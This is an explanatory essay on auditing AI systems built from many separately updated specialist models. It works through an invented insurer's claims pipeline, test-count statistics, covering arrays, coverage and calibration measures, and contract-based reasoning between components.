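# Auditing AI systems made of many specialist models that are updated separately

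## Systems built from many specialist models, and what an audit of one must establish

Many services that look like one AI system are several AI models joined by ordinary software. One model reads a document, another sorts it, a third drafts a reply, and a program carries the results from each to the next. Each of these models is a specialist model, meaning that someone has trained, fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one job) or configured it for one bounded task. A composite system is one whose behaviour comes from several components working together, at least two of them models. A component is any part that can change independently of the others, including the models, the prompts (standing written instructions) that steer them, the filters that block unwanted output, the tools the models call and the document indexes they search. An organisation's fleet is all the specialist models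 it has in service.

A composite system is harder to audit than a single fixed model because its owner can replace any component on any day, and an audit covers only the components in place when it was done.

These systems have no settled name. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defined a "compound AI system" as one that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. This term is broader than "composite system", since it would include one model with a search engine attached. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) lists "multi-agent systems", "language model pipelines" and "language model programs" as overlapping terms, so a supplier may use any of these four names for much the same design.

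It is also hard to say how many components a system has, because the number depends on the level of detail chosen. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor sees one component, while people with inside access see a model, filters that process its output, queues for human review and layers of customisation.

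### How the models fit together

The simplest arrangement has several models and a router that decides which of them handles each request. GPT-5 worked this way at its launch in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from live use, including how often users switched models by hand, so the router could change without anything a customer would recognise as a release.

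A chain feeds the output of each model to the next. Google's AlphaCode 2, an example from Zaharia and colleagues, uses fine-tuned language models to write up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem, then runs, clusters and scores them to choose a few to submit. Later models in a chain often receive only the output of earlier ones, not the original input, so they treat an early mistake as fact.

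An adapter is a small set of added weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that turns a shared base model into a specialist. Adapters save memory and training cost. An organisation can keep one large base model loaded and switch adapters for each job, so what its staff call ten models may be one model with ten adapters. These specialists can inherit the same faults from the base, and a new base can disrupt all of them at once. To identify which specialists are affected, an auditor needs each model's lineage, meaning the record of the base model, data and earlier versions that went into it.

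Some systems are built from agents, which are models that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code, and can hand work to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of agents might write a financial report. Agent A, the coordinator, asks Agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and Agent A writes the summary. With a router or a fixed chain, an engineer can list the possible routes in advance, but agents may choose the route while the job is running. Neumann and Singh expect some agents to search for outside services and choose one as they work.

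### Why organisations build them

The most obvious reason to build a system from specialist models is cost. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, and that cheaper specialists will handle them instead. They cite Eric Drexler's 2019 case for modular AI services as a forerunner. Zaharia and colleagues argue that redesigning a system can improve results faster than training a better model. In their illustration, tripling the training budget might raise the share of coding-contest problems a model solves from 30% to 35%, while a system that samples the existing model many times and tests each answer might reach 80%. They also value the control a system gives developers, who can filter a model's output or restrict its search to files that a particular user may open. Training alone guarantees neither.

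Saving money this way can lower the quality of the answers. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports on QARouter, a question-answering system in which a small classifier estimates how hard each question is and sends it either to a local model or to a paid one. With routing alone, the best pair of models cost 27% less than using GPT-4o-mini for everything, but its F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, was 6.1 points lower, at 87.6. A more awkward finding for an auditor is that the best number of passages to retrieve for each question changed when the router's threshold changed, so engineers could not tune the two settings separately.

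In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the system has seven agents. One plans the work, one guards data security, and others check the policy, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due. The seventh, which Allianz calls the audit agent, writes up what the others decided, and a human decides on payment. Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that the system cut the time to process a claim from about seven days to less than one. The same document reports that Allianz fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, so not every such system leaves the final decision to a human.

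Aviva's claims operation in Britain is larger. McKinsey, the consultancy that advised Aviva, says more than 80 AI models were built for the operation, covering the steps from first report to settlement.

### An invented insurer

Companies publish little about how their models fit together, so this section uses an invented example. An insurer's claims system has one router and 40 specialist models, including a document reader, a medical-code extractor, a coverage checker, a fraud scorer and a letter writer. Each claim passes through three to six of the specialist models. The insurer replaces each model about once a month, on no common schedule, so on average it replaces one of the 40 about every 18 hours.

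A policyholder breaks her wrist on holiday on 4 March 2026. Her policy runs until 31 March. On 20 April she sends in a hospital invoice. The router classes the claim as a travel injury and sends it through five models. The document reader extracts the names, amounts and dates, and the medical-code extractor turns the doctor's description into a standard diagnosis code. The coverage checker compares the treatment date with the policy, and the fraud scorer checks for anything unusual. The letter writer drafts the reply, and the insurer pays the claim.

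Suppose the insurer had installed a new document reader the day before because it reads handwriting better. The old reader converted every date to the form 2026-03-04. The new one copies dates as written, and the invoice has 04/03/2026. The coverage checker, which came from a different team, reads dates with slashes month first. It takes the treatment date as 3 April, three days after the policy ended, and marks the claim as not covered. The fraud scorer uses the same date and finds treatment abroad weeks after the return flight, so it raises her score. The letter writer drafts a refusal. A claims handler has to approve refusals, but the summary on the handler's screen shows the same wrong date.

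Both teams had tested their models. The reader's tests compared its dates with the invoices and accepted any notation, so 04/03/2026 counted as correct. The coverage checker's tests used stored inputs from the old reader. This is an interaction failure, which appears only when components run together, even though each passes its own tests.

It would also be easy to miss. Suppose the checker switches to day-first reading whenever the month would be impossible, as with 17/03/2026. Then it reads every date after the 12th of a month correctly, as well as dates like 5 May, where the day and month are the same number. It misreads the other 132 dates in a year, about 36%. Many of those misreadings do no harm because both readings fall inside the policy period, so most claims go through as before.

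### Test, evaluation, audit, monitoring

People use these four words loosely, but the differences between them affect what a result can support. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes definitions for some of them. It uses evaluation as the broad term for any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria. A test is a stricter kind of evaluation that measures a defined characteristic by a repeatable procedure. For example, running the document reader on 2,000 stored invoices and counting the correct dates is a test. Interviewing claims handlers about which letters confuse customers is evaluation by another method.

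An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria, by someone accountable for the verdict. It draws on tests, but under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records and claims as well as its technology. At the insurer, the records would include the log of which reader was running on 20 April and the name of the person who approved it. Nemo's audit agent is a component of the system, not an auditor in this sense, though an auditor might use its summaries as evidence.

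Specialists use the word "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves it for examining the technology and uses "assurance" for examining both the technology and the process around it, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after something has gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers only companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, not those that merely deploy them, so the insurer would fall outside its scope. But it also holds that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying frontier model or system has had its own audit. An insurer building on a bought-in frontier model would therefore have to rely on someone else's auditor.

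*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial operation. It divides monitoring into six kinds, which range from checking whether the system still works as intended to checking whether it complies with the rules and how it affects society. A daily chart of the insurer's refusal rate would be monitoring. It could reveal the date error, but only after the letter writer had sent some refusals, and only if their number stood out from ordinary variation.

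The vocabulary may change again. NIST invited comments until 6 October 2026 on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### Four questions for the auditor

An audit of a composite system has to answer four questions:

1. Which components are running?
2. Does each one do its task?
3. Do they behave acceptably together?
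4. Will the answers still hold after the next update?

An audit must first establish the system's configuration, which is the exact set of component versions running at one moment. Without a record of it, nobody can say which system a test result describes. At the insurer, a configuration lasts 18 hours on average, so two identical claims filed on Monday and Wednesday may be handled by different configurations. Using outside suppliers makes configurations harder to record because, as Neumann and Singh observe, each party in the supply chain can usually see only the components it manages. If the insurer rents its letter-writing model from another company, it may have a product name on file but no version number.

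Most testing effort goes into checking whether each model does its task, and the results depend on coverage and the grader as well as the model. Coverage is the share of relevant inputs, components, combinations or configurations that the tests have exercised. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output is acceptable. The reader's grader passed 04/03/2026 because nobody had specified that notation mattered. Graders also err in less obvious ways. When OpenAI used a model to check GPT-5's factual claims, human reviewers agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to catch more errors than the humans did. That may be right, but the disagreements show how much a test score can depend on the grader.

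Engineers can partly address problems of joint behaviour with a contract, a written statement of what a component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. A contract requiring dates in year-month-day order would have exposed the new reader's date order as a breach. Other interaction failures don't breach any such requirement. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier labels the case a mental-health crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic reply, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report on file. Every format is correct and each step is defensible on its own. NIST's draft gives a general reason to expect such cases. It says that the usual method for complex technology is to evaluate the sub-units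 and then their integration, but that AI models are often too unpredictable for anyone to reason about how they will affect the parts around them.

An update can invalidate all three answers. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. A negative flip is a single case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Drift is any change in behaviour over time, whether or not anyone announced an update. Organisations try to prevent regressions with release gates, which block an update until it passes set tests, but a gate that had run only the document reader's own tests would have let the new reader through. Organisations also reuse old results. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting in which the reasoning model uses more computation in parallel, because it judged the results for the ordinary setting to be strong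 proxies. The insurer replaces models 40 times a month, and each time it has to judge whether old results still apply. If its auditor needs three weeks to reach a verdict, the insurer will make about 28 replacements between the first test and the signing of the audit.

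## How many tests it takes: the arithmetic of coverage

The number of tests an auditor needs to run largely determines how soon they can reach a verdict. Probability sets a minimum for that number, and the minimum rises quickly for a fleet of 40 models.

### One model

Suppose the insurer wants to show that its new document reader makes an error on fewer than 1 invoice in 1,000. The auditor draws invoices at random from real claims, runs the reader on each and finds no errors. A reader that failed on exactly 1 invoice in 1,000 would pass one test with probability 0.999, and n tests in a row with probability 0.999^n. The auditor picks n so that this would happen at most 5% of the time:

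0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The auditor therefore needs 2,995 tests without an error. Statisticians describe the result as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a reader with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass all 2,995 tests at most one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that this reader is good enough, which also depends on how often the insurer's suppliers deliver bad ones. Dividing three by the target failure rate gives nearly the same number, here 3,000.

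This procedure can fail good models. A reader that fails on only 1 invoice in 10,000, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 tests. Allowing one error in 4,742 tests gives the same 95% confidence, but the auditor has to choose this plan before testing begins. Starting with 2,995 tests and extending the run only after seeing an error gives a bad model two chances to pass.

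The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the grader catches every error. If the grader catches only 80% of errors, the auditor needs 3,744 clean tests. The document reader's grader would have missed the date error no matter how many invoices the auditor ran.

### Forty models

Forty models at 2,995 tests each need 119,800 tests. If a person takes two minutes to check each result, that comes to about 4,000 hours, or 25 people working full time for a month. The insurer replaces every model about once a month, so it would need those 25 people permanently.

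Even then, it could not claim 95% confidence in the whole fleet. Suppose all 40 models failed on exactly 1 case in 1,000. Each would have a 5% chance of a clean run. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one model passed undeservedly would be 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% among the claims. Each model gets 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and the number of tests per model becomes

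n ≥ ln 0.00125 / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,681.3

That means 6,682 tests per model and 267,280 for the fleet. The correction works even when the models' errors are related. This matters because several of the 40 may be adapters on the same base model. A variant that assumes independence would require only 1,000 fewer tests across the fleet.

The number of tests per model grows slowly with the number of claims. The insurer makes about 480 replacements a year, and 95% confidence in all 480 at once needs 9,165 tests per replacement, only 37% more than for 40. The total is still 4.4 million tests a year. The correction also makes good models more likely to fail. With 6,682 tests, a model ten times better than the target has a 49% chance of making at least one error, so about half the models in a fleet that good would fail. An auditor might prefer to test only some of the models, but that requires a reason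 to think the untested models resemble the tested ones.

Testing the whole system avoids most of this arithmetic. If the auditor sends 2,995 random claims through the insurer's system and every outcome is right, the system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, however many models it has. But the result applies only to the configuration tested, and each configuration lasts about 18 hours. Random claims also rarely test the models that are rarely used. A specialist model that handles 1 claim in 100 would process about 30 of the 2,995, and 30 correct outcomes show only that its failure rate is below about 9.5%, at the same confidence.

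### Combinations of models and versions

The 40 models form 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2) and 9,880 triples (40 × 39 × 38 / 6). At 2,995 tests each, covering every pair would take about 2.3 million tests, and covering every triple would take about 29.6 million.

Keeping several versions of each model multiplies the number of configurations to test. Suppose the insurer keeps three versions of each of its 40 models: the current one, the previous one in case of trouble, and a candidate replacement. The system has 3^40 possible configurations, or about 1.2 × 10^19. A machine that tried a million per second would need about 385,000 years to test them all.

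Most of these configurations will never exist, because the insurer runs only about 480 a year. A claim that passes through five models depends only on the versions of those five, so with three versions of each there are 3^5 = 243 possibilities. But the auditor doesn't know in advance which configurations the insurer will use, because suppliers miss deadlines and engineers put old versions back when something breaks.

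A covering array is a list of configurations that includes every combination of settings of a chosen size, such as every pair, at least once. The table below shows one for four of the insurer's models, each with versions A, B and C. There are 81 possible configurations, but the nine in the table include every pairing of versions for any two models.

| Configuration | Document reader | Code extractor | Coverage checker | Letter writer |
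|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | C | C | C |
| 4 | B | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | B | C | A |
| 6 | B | C | A | B |
| 7 | C | A | C | B |
| 8 | C | B | A | C |
| 9 | C | C | B | A |

The same table works for all 40 models. Each model gets a different three-digit label made from the digits 0 to 3, which allows 64 labels. In the first nine configurations, a model follows the column that matches its first digit. In the next nine it follows the column for its second digit, and in the last nine the column for its third. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so in at least one block of nine the two models follow different columns and all nine of their version pairs appear. These 27 configurations cover all 7,020 version pairs (780 × 9). Covering all 266,760 version triples takes more configurations, but a standard counting argument shows that 332 are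 enough.

Each configuration still needs enough claims that some pass through every pair of models that can meet on a route. With 2,995 claims each, the 27 configurations would take 80,865 tests, fewer than the 119,800 needed to test the 40 models one by one. This reduction depends on the assumption that almost all failures come from a single model or a pair.

### Whether failures involve only a few factors

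Some evidence suggests that most faults in ordinary software depend on only a few conditions coinciding. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores and processes scientific data with the results of earlier studies. One of those studies covered recalls of medical devices. Among the 109 recalls with enough detail to show how many conditions caused the fault, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults, and none needed more than four conditions. In a study of an early Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. From findings like these, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all four-way to six-way combinations can be "effectively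 exhaustive", though such testing doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, which makes 10^20 combinations. Covering every combination of values for each pair of inputs takes at least 100 tests, and one tool produced a set of 180 that does. They estimate that about 20,000 tests would do the same for every group of four inputs.

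However, testing all pairs of input values was much less effective in one case that resembles a composite system, the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. The tests found more than 80% of the faults in two categories of planning error, but only about half of those in the software's engine and interfaces. The insurer's date error was an interface fault too. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, which can change from job to job in systems of agents.

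Learned models may not follow the same pattern. A fault in hand-written code often sits behind a condition such as "altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2", and programmers rarely write conditions with many terms. A neural network has no such written conditions, and its output can depend a little on every part of the input.

*Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction* (Khadka, Shree and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on three datasets (income, mushrooms and breast cancer) with three simple kinds of classifier, and found that a subset of the input features determined most predictions. But it studied both right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't show how many factors it takes to cause a failure.

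In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested four image models and one text model on inputs distorted in several ways at once, for example with blur and changed brightness, or with typos and synonyms. Three kinds of distortion at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 settings. They ran the 91 settings with at most two distortions, then trained a small model on the results to predict accuracy in the 125 settings with all three. Across the 216 settings, more than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, though this count includes the settings used for training. Where all three distortions were strong, the largest error in average accuracy was about 11 points.

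That is useful for finding conditions in which a model does badly, but it is too coarse for the insurer's target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because 10 percentage points is 100 times that rate. Neither study varied the versions of models in a composite system. The insurer can reasonably plan tests on the assumption that failures involve only a few components, but little direct evidence supports that assumption.

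### Coverage of settings and coverage of inputs

The insurer could use a covering array to test 100% of version pairs and still miss the date error, and so refuse the claim for the broken wrist. The array would pair the new document reader with the coverage checker, but the test would reveal the error only if the invoice had a date that triggered it. Suppose the policy runs from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026 and treatment dates are spread evenly over the year. Swapping day and month moves the treatment outside the policy period for 54 of the 365 dates, or about 15%. A single random test claim would therefore miss the error about 85% of the time, and the insurer would need 19 such claims for a 95% chance of catching it.

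Testers can also include input features in the array, such as the date format, the language and whether the invoice is handwritten. But an array needs a finite list of values for every factor. As *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes, testers have to divide continuous quantities into categories. They then assume that a model treats all values in a category alike. A tester who chose "numeric date" as a category would group 17/03/2026 with 04/03/2026, although the coverage checker reads only the first correctly.

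*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) deals with part of this problem by using covering arrays for the discrete settings of a simulated drive and an automated search for failures over the continuous ones. This works well in a simulator, where a program can generate new scenes and measure how close the car came to a crash, but a claims department has no equally simple way to measure how close a letter came to being wrong.

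Some researchers tried to avoid choosing input categories by measuring coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its computing units) whose output exceeds a set threshold in at least one test. Programmers often measure the share of code lines that their tests run, but a neural network runs much the same code for every input, so line coverage reveals little about it, while neuron coverage varies more. In the paper's experiments, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks.

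Researchers then disputed whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the test generators in earlier studies had found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to fool a model, and that coverage contributed little. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues rewarded a test generator for raising coverage and found that it then exposed fewer defects and produced less natural inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that another group retrained models on coverage-driven tests and found that the models' quality did not rise with coverage.

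Most of this work used image models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined several coverage measures on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the added coverage came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples (an increase of 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction). The measures were better at detecting variety, agreeing with one other measure of diversity in 26 of 33 set-ups and with another in 30. An auditor could therefore use neuron coverage to spot repetitive tests, but high coverage is weak evidence that the tests would have found the model's errors.

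### Very low failure rates

A target of 1 in 1,000 is modest for some uses. For 1 in a million, the same formula gives 2,995,731 clean tests for one model. Aviation engineers sometimes require a failure rate below one in a billion per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years on one machine.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli described this problem in a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered ways around it, including building several versions of a program separately and having them check one another. If two versions each failed once in 1,000 cases and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million cases. But showing that failures this rare are independent would also take an enormous number of tests.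 The insurer would have good reason to doubt that its two models fail independently if they shared a base model.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). A tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then sees a long run without failures, should give only about even odds that the next run of the same length will also be free of failures. After 2,995 clean tests, the document reader would still have about a 50% chance of making at least one error in the next 2,995 invoices. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products, and judged that adding it would still not be enough to confirm the highest levels of reliability.

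Frequent updates lower the limit further. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a month and each passes through 4.5 models on average. Each of the 40 models processes about 11,250 claims before the insurer replaces it. If people graded all of those results and found no errors, they could show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 3,750. Showing a lower rate would require more test cases than the insurer has real claims, or evidence from earlier versions, which is only as reliable as the argument that the new version behaves like the old one.

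### Rare errors and calibration

The calculations so far concern failure rates. In *The Verification Tax*, a single-author preprint, Wang (2026) examines how many tests it takes to measure calibration instead. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A model can have a low failure rate and still be badly calibrated, which would matter if the insurer sent only low-confidence claims to a human.

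Wang studies expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. His main result is that, in the worst case, the best possible estimate of it from randomly drawn tests has an error that shrinks in proportion to

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Here m is the number of test cases with known correct answers, ε (epsilon) is the model's error rate, and L limits how sharply the calibration gap can change as confidence changes.

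The cube root comes from balancing two sources of error. To estimate the gap, a tester sorts the answers into B groups by confidence. If the groups are wide, overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another, which causes an error of up to L/B. If they are narrow, each contains few cases, which causes random error of about √(εB/m). The two errors are equal when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3), which gives a total error of about (Lε/m)^(1/3). Wang also proves that no other method can improve on this by more than about a logarithmic factor.

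Suppose the coverage checker has an error rate of 5% and L is 1. Leaving out constant factors, 2,995 tests would measure its calibration error to within about 2.6 percentage points. Measuring it to within one point would take about 50,000 tests, and halving that margin would take eight times as many. Wang compares accuracy and calibration measurements on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. With an error rate of 16%, he puts the smallest detectable difference at 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration. His formula and one of his tables give 2.5 for calibration, which is about four times the figure for accuracy.

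Wang summarises this as "better models are harder to audit", but the difficulty grows only because people expect more precision from a better model. With a fixed number of tests, a lower error rate makes the calibration estimate more precise in absolute terms. If the estimate has to be accurate to half the error rate, the formula gives 8L/ε² tests, which is 3,200 at an error rate of 5% and 80,000 at 1%.

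A tester who can choose the test inputs needs far fewer labels. The tester first spreads half of the budget over different confidence levels to learn where the model is overconfident or underconfident. The other half goes to the levels where this is clear, to measure how far confidence differs from accuracy. The error then shrinks in proportion to √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. For the coverage checker, one-point precision would take about 500 labelled cases instead of 50,000, again ignoring constant factors. With 2,000 labelled questions from MMLU, Wang reports errors of less than one percentage point for each of three models. The method saves labels more than computing time, because the tester may have to run the model on many cases to find enough at the right confidence level.

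Wang also argues that when m·ε is below about 1, meaning a tester can expect to see less than one error, no method can detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate itself. If a model is wrong once in 10,000 cases, 2,995 tests are too few, because m·ε ≈ 0.3. The zero-failure calculation similarly requires enough tests to expect about three failures at the target rate.

Wang proves that when L is at least 1, evaluation without labels has a worst-case error of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many cases the tester examines. The proof compares two situations in which a model receives the same inputs and gives the same answers with the same confidence. In one, the answers are as accurate as that confidence implies, and in the other they are much less accurate. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell the situations apart, so any estimate must be badly wrong in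 at least one. Wang applies this result to language models used as graders.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that relies on the model's answers alone, without any evidence about how often the grader is right. Such graders may still be useful, because one that can work out the right answer, or look up the policy's end date, in effect supplies labels, though some will be wrong.

Wang's experiments are weaker than the proof. He tested whether a model's confidence predicts the size of its calibration gap and found no significant relationship in 80% of cases according to the abstract, or 89% according to a later section. Some of these correlations appear to rest on very few points. One correlation of −0.50 has a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give, and three are too few to reveal much. Another table lists a model with an error rate of 100% on WinoGrande, a test with two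 possible answers per question, which suggests a scoring fault. Wang's separate theorem on chains of models relies on further assumptions about how they connect.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that in a live service, the correct answers needed as labels may arrive late or never. The insurer might learn that it wrongly refused a claim only when the policyholder appeals. If the appeal takes two months, the insurer will already have replaced the document reader that copied the date.

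## What tests of the parts can prove about the whole

An end-to-end test of the claims system is valid only until the next model is replaced, on average about 18 hours later. Results for single models could last longer. If the coverage checker hasn't changed since the auditor examined it, the auditor could save a lot of work by applying that result to every later configuration that includes the checker. This is justified only if tests of the parts can prove something about the whole.

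### The case for specialist models

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a case for building AI from specialists, in response to the fear that advanced AI would be a single superintelligent agent pursuing its own goals. It proposes that a collection of services, each with a bounded task, could do the same work. Developers can test such services before release, and Drexler argues that a system of distinct parts is easier to design, test and upgrade than one undifferentiated model.

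Drexler expects that deep-learning models may stay opaque, but his argument doesn't depend on seeing inside them. Engineers can still control what information enters each model and watch what passes between models. This supports one kind of conclusion about the whole system without any statistics. A component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. If no component on the route to the letter writer holds a policyholder's medical history, the letter cannot quote from it. Drexler accepts that this limit is somewhat inexact, because a model can infer information it wasn't given. For example, it might infer a cancer diagnosis from the name of a clinic on an invoice.

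Drexler also expected a model optimised for one task to lack skills far from that task, just as a translation system cannot plan a route for a car. This expectation has held up less well, because companies now make many specialists from general language models. The insurer's letter writer may be a general model with an adapter, and if so, it can probably also write code or assess a claim if prompted to. After the release of GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected separate specialised systems, and that language models had weakened his argument that a single general agent would be more complex to build. He still thought one powerful agent was riskier than an equally capable system of task-focused ones. An auditor can therefore still rely on limits to what a component receives and may do, but not on the narrowness of its official task.

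Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that the approach would hold up as AI improved. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide cleanly. To write his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work.

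Ngo's objection about interfaces matters most for auditing. He expected modules that exchange messages people can understand to lose out to modules that learn their own way of communicating. Suppose the insurer's coverage checker made fewer errors when the document reader sent it a long list of numbers instead of a date. But nobody could write down what the numbers were supposed to mean, or notice when an update changed their meaning.

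He also worried about the service that coordinates the modules. To combine them for new tasks, it may need broad knowledge and long-term plans, which would make it much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about whether such a design could compete. Despite these doubts, Ngo thought that a superintelligent system of services was less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent, and that modular systems were worth studying.

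### Contracts between components

Computer scientists have a method for drawing conclusions about a whole from its parts, called assume-guarantee reasoning. It starts from the fact that a component's behaviour depends on its surroundings. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the general problem of verification as

E, M ⊨ P

which means that the system M has the property P in the environment E. For the coverage checker, the environment includes the document reader. Assume-guarantee reasoning relies on each component having a contract. Simple contracts for these two might be:

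| Component | May assume | Must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The invoice is legible and has one treatment date | It outputs that date in year-month-day order |
| Coverage checker | Its input is the treatment date in year-month-day order | It marks the claim as covered exactly when the date falls within the policy period |

The reader's guarantee is the same as the checker's assumption, so the contracts fit. For any claim with a legible invoice and one treatment date, the reader's contract ensures that the checker receives the right date in the right order, and the checker's contract ensures that it then marks the claim correctly. So if both components always meet their contracts, the pair handles every such claim correctly, including claims that nobody has tested. For the broken wrist, the checker would receive 4 March as 2026-03-04, which is within a policy that runs until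 31 March.

The main advantage for a fleet that changes often is that the conclusion still holds after a suitable replacement. If a new reader assumes less or guarantees more than the old one, the auditor doesn't need to look at the checker again. But the reader that the insurer installed in April guaranteed less, because it copied dates as written. An auditor who worked this way would check 40 contracts and the places where they meet, instead of the 3^40 possible configurations.

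The argument needs an order in which the components work. Suppose the reader settled unclear dates by using the checker to find which possible date fell within the policy, while the checker relied on the reader for the date. Each could then make a mistake without breaching its contract, because its assumption about the other was false. Agents that pass work back and forth can easily create loops like this, and proofs about loops need extra steps to show that the first message is sound.

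Contracts are hard to write for learned models. An engineer can define date order precisely, but it is harder to define what makes a letter clear and fair. Wing notes that verification can only cover what people can formalise, and that some desirable properties may never be formalisable. Some properties also don't belong to a single component. Any of the five models on a route could cause the insurer to refuse more claims from one nationality than another, so a guarantee about one of them would not rule this out. Wing lists as open questions which properties behave this way and how a verified property of a component "lifts" to the system.

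Language models could help to write contracts, but so far they do it badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation can be valid but apply to the wrong requirement.

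### Contracts that hold most of the time

Even with a good contract, a learned model will sometimes breach it. This weakens the conclusion about the whole but doesn't destroy it. Suppose a claim passes through five models, and each breaches its contract on at most 1 claim in 1,000. In the worst case, all the breaches fall on different claims, so

P(at least one breach) ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.005

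If the contracts are complete and fit together, the system therefore gets at least 995 claims in 1,000 right. This holds even if the models' errors are related, as they may be when the models share a base model.

Testing each model separately is an inefficient way to learn the route's failure rate, though. For 95% confidence that all five models have error rates below 1 in 1,000, each model needs 4,603 tests without an error, or 23,015 altogether. Sending 598 random claims through the whole route without an error would show the same thing about the route, that its failure rate is below 5 in 1,000. After one model is replaced, testing the new model takes 4,603 tests, while retesting the route takes 598. Tests of the parts have other uses, such as showing which model is at fault and checking models that random claims seldom reach.

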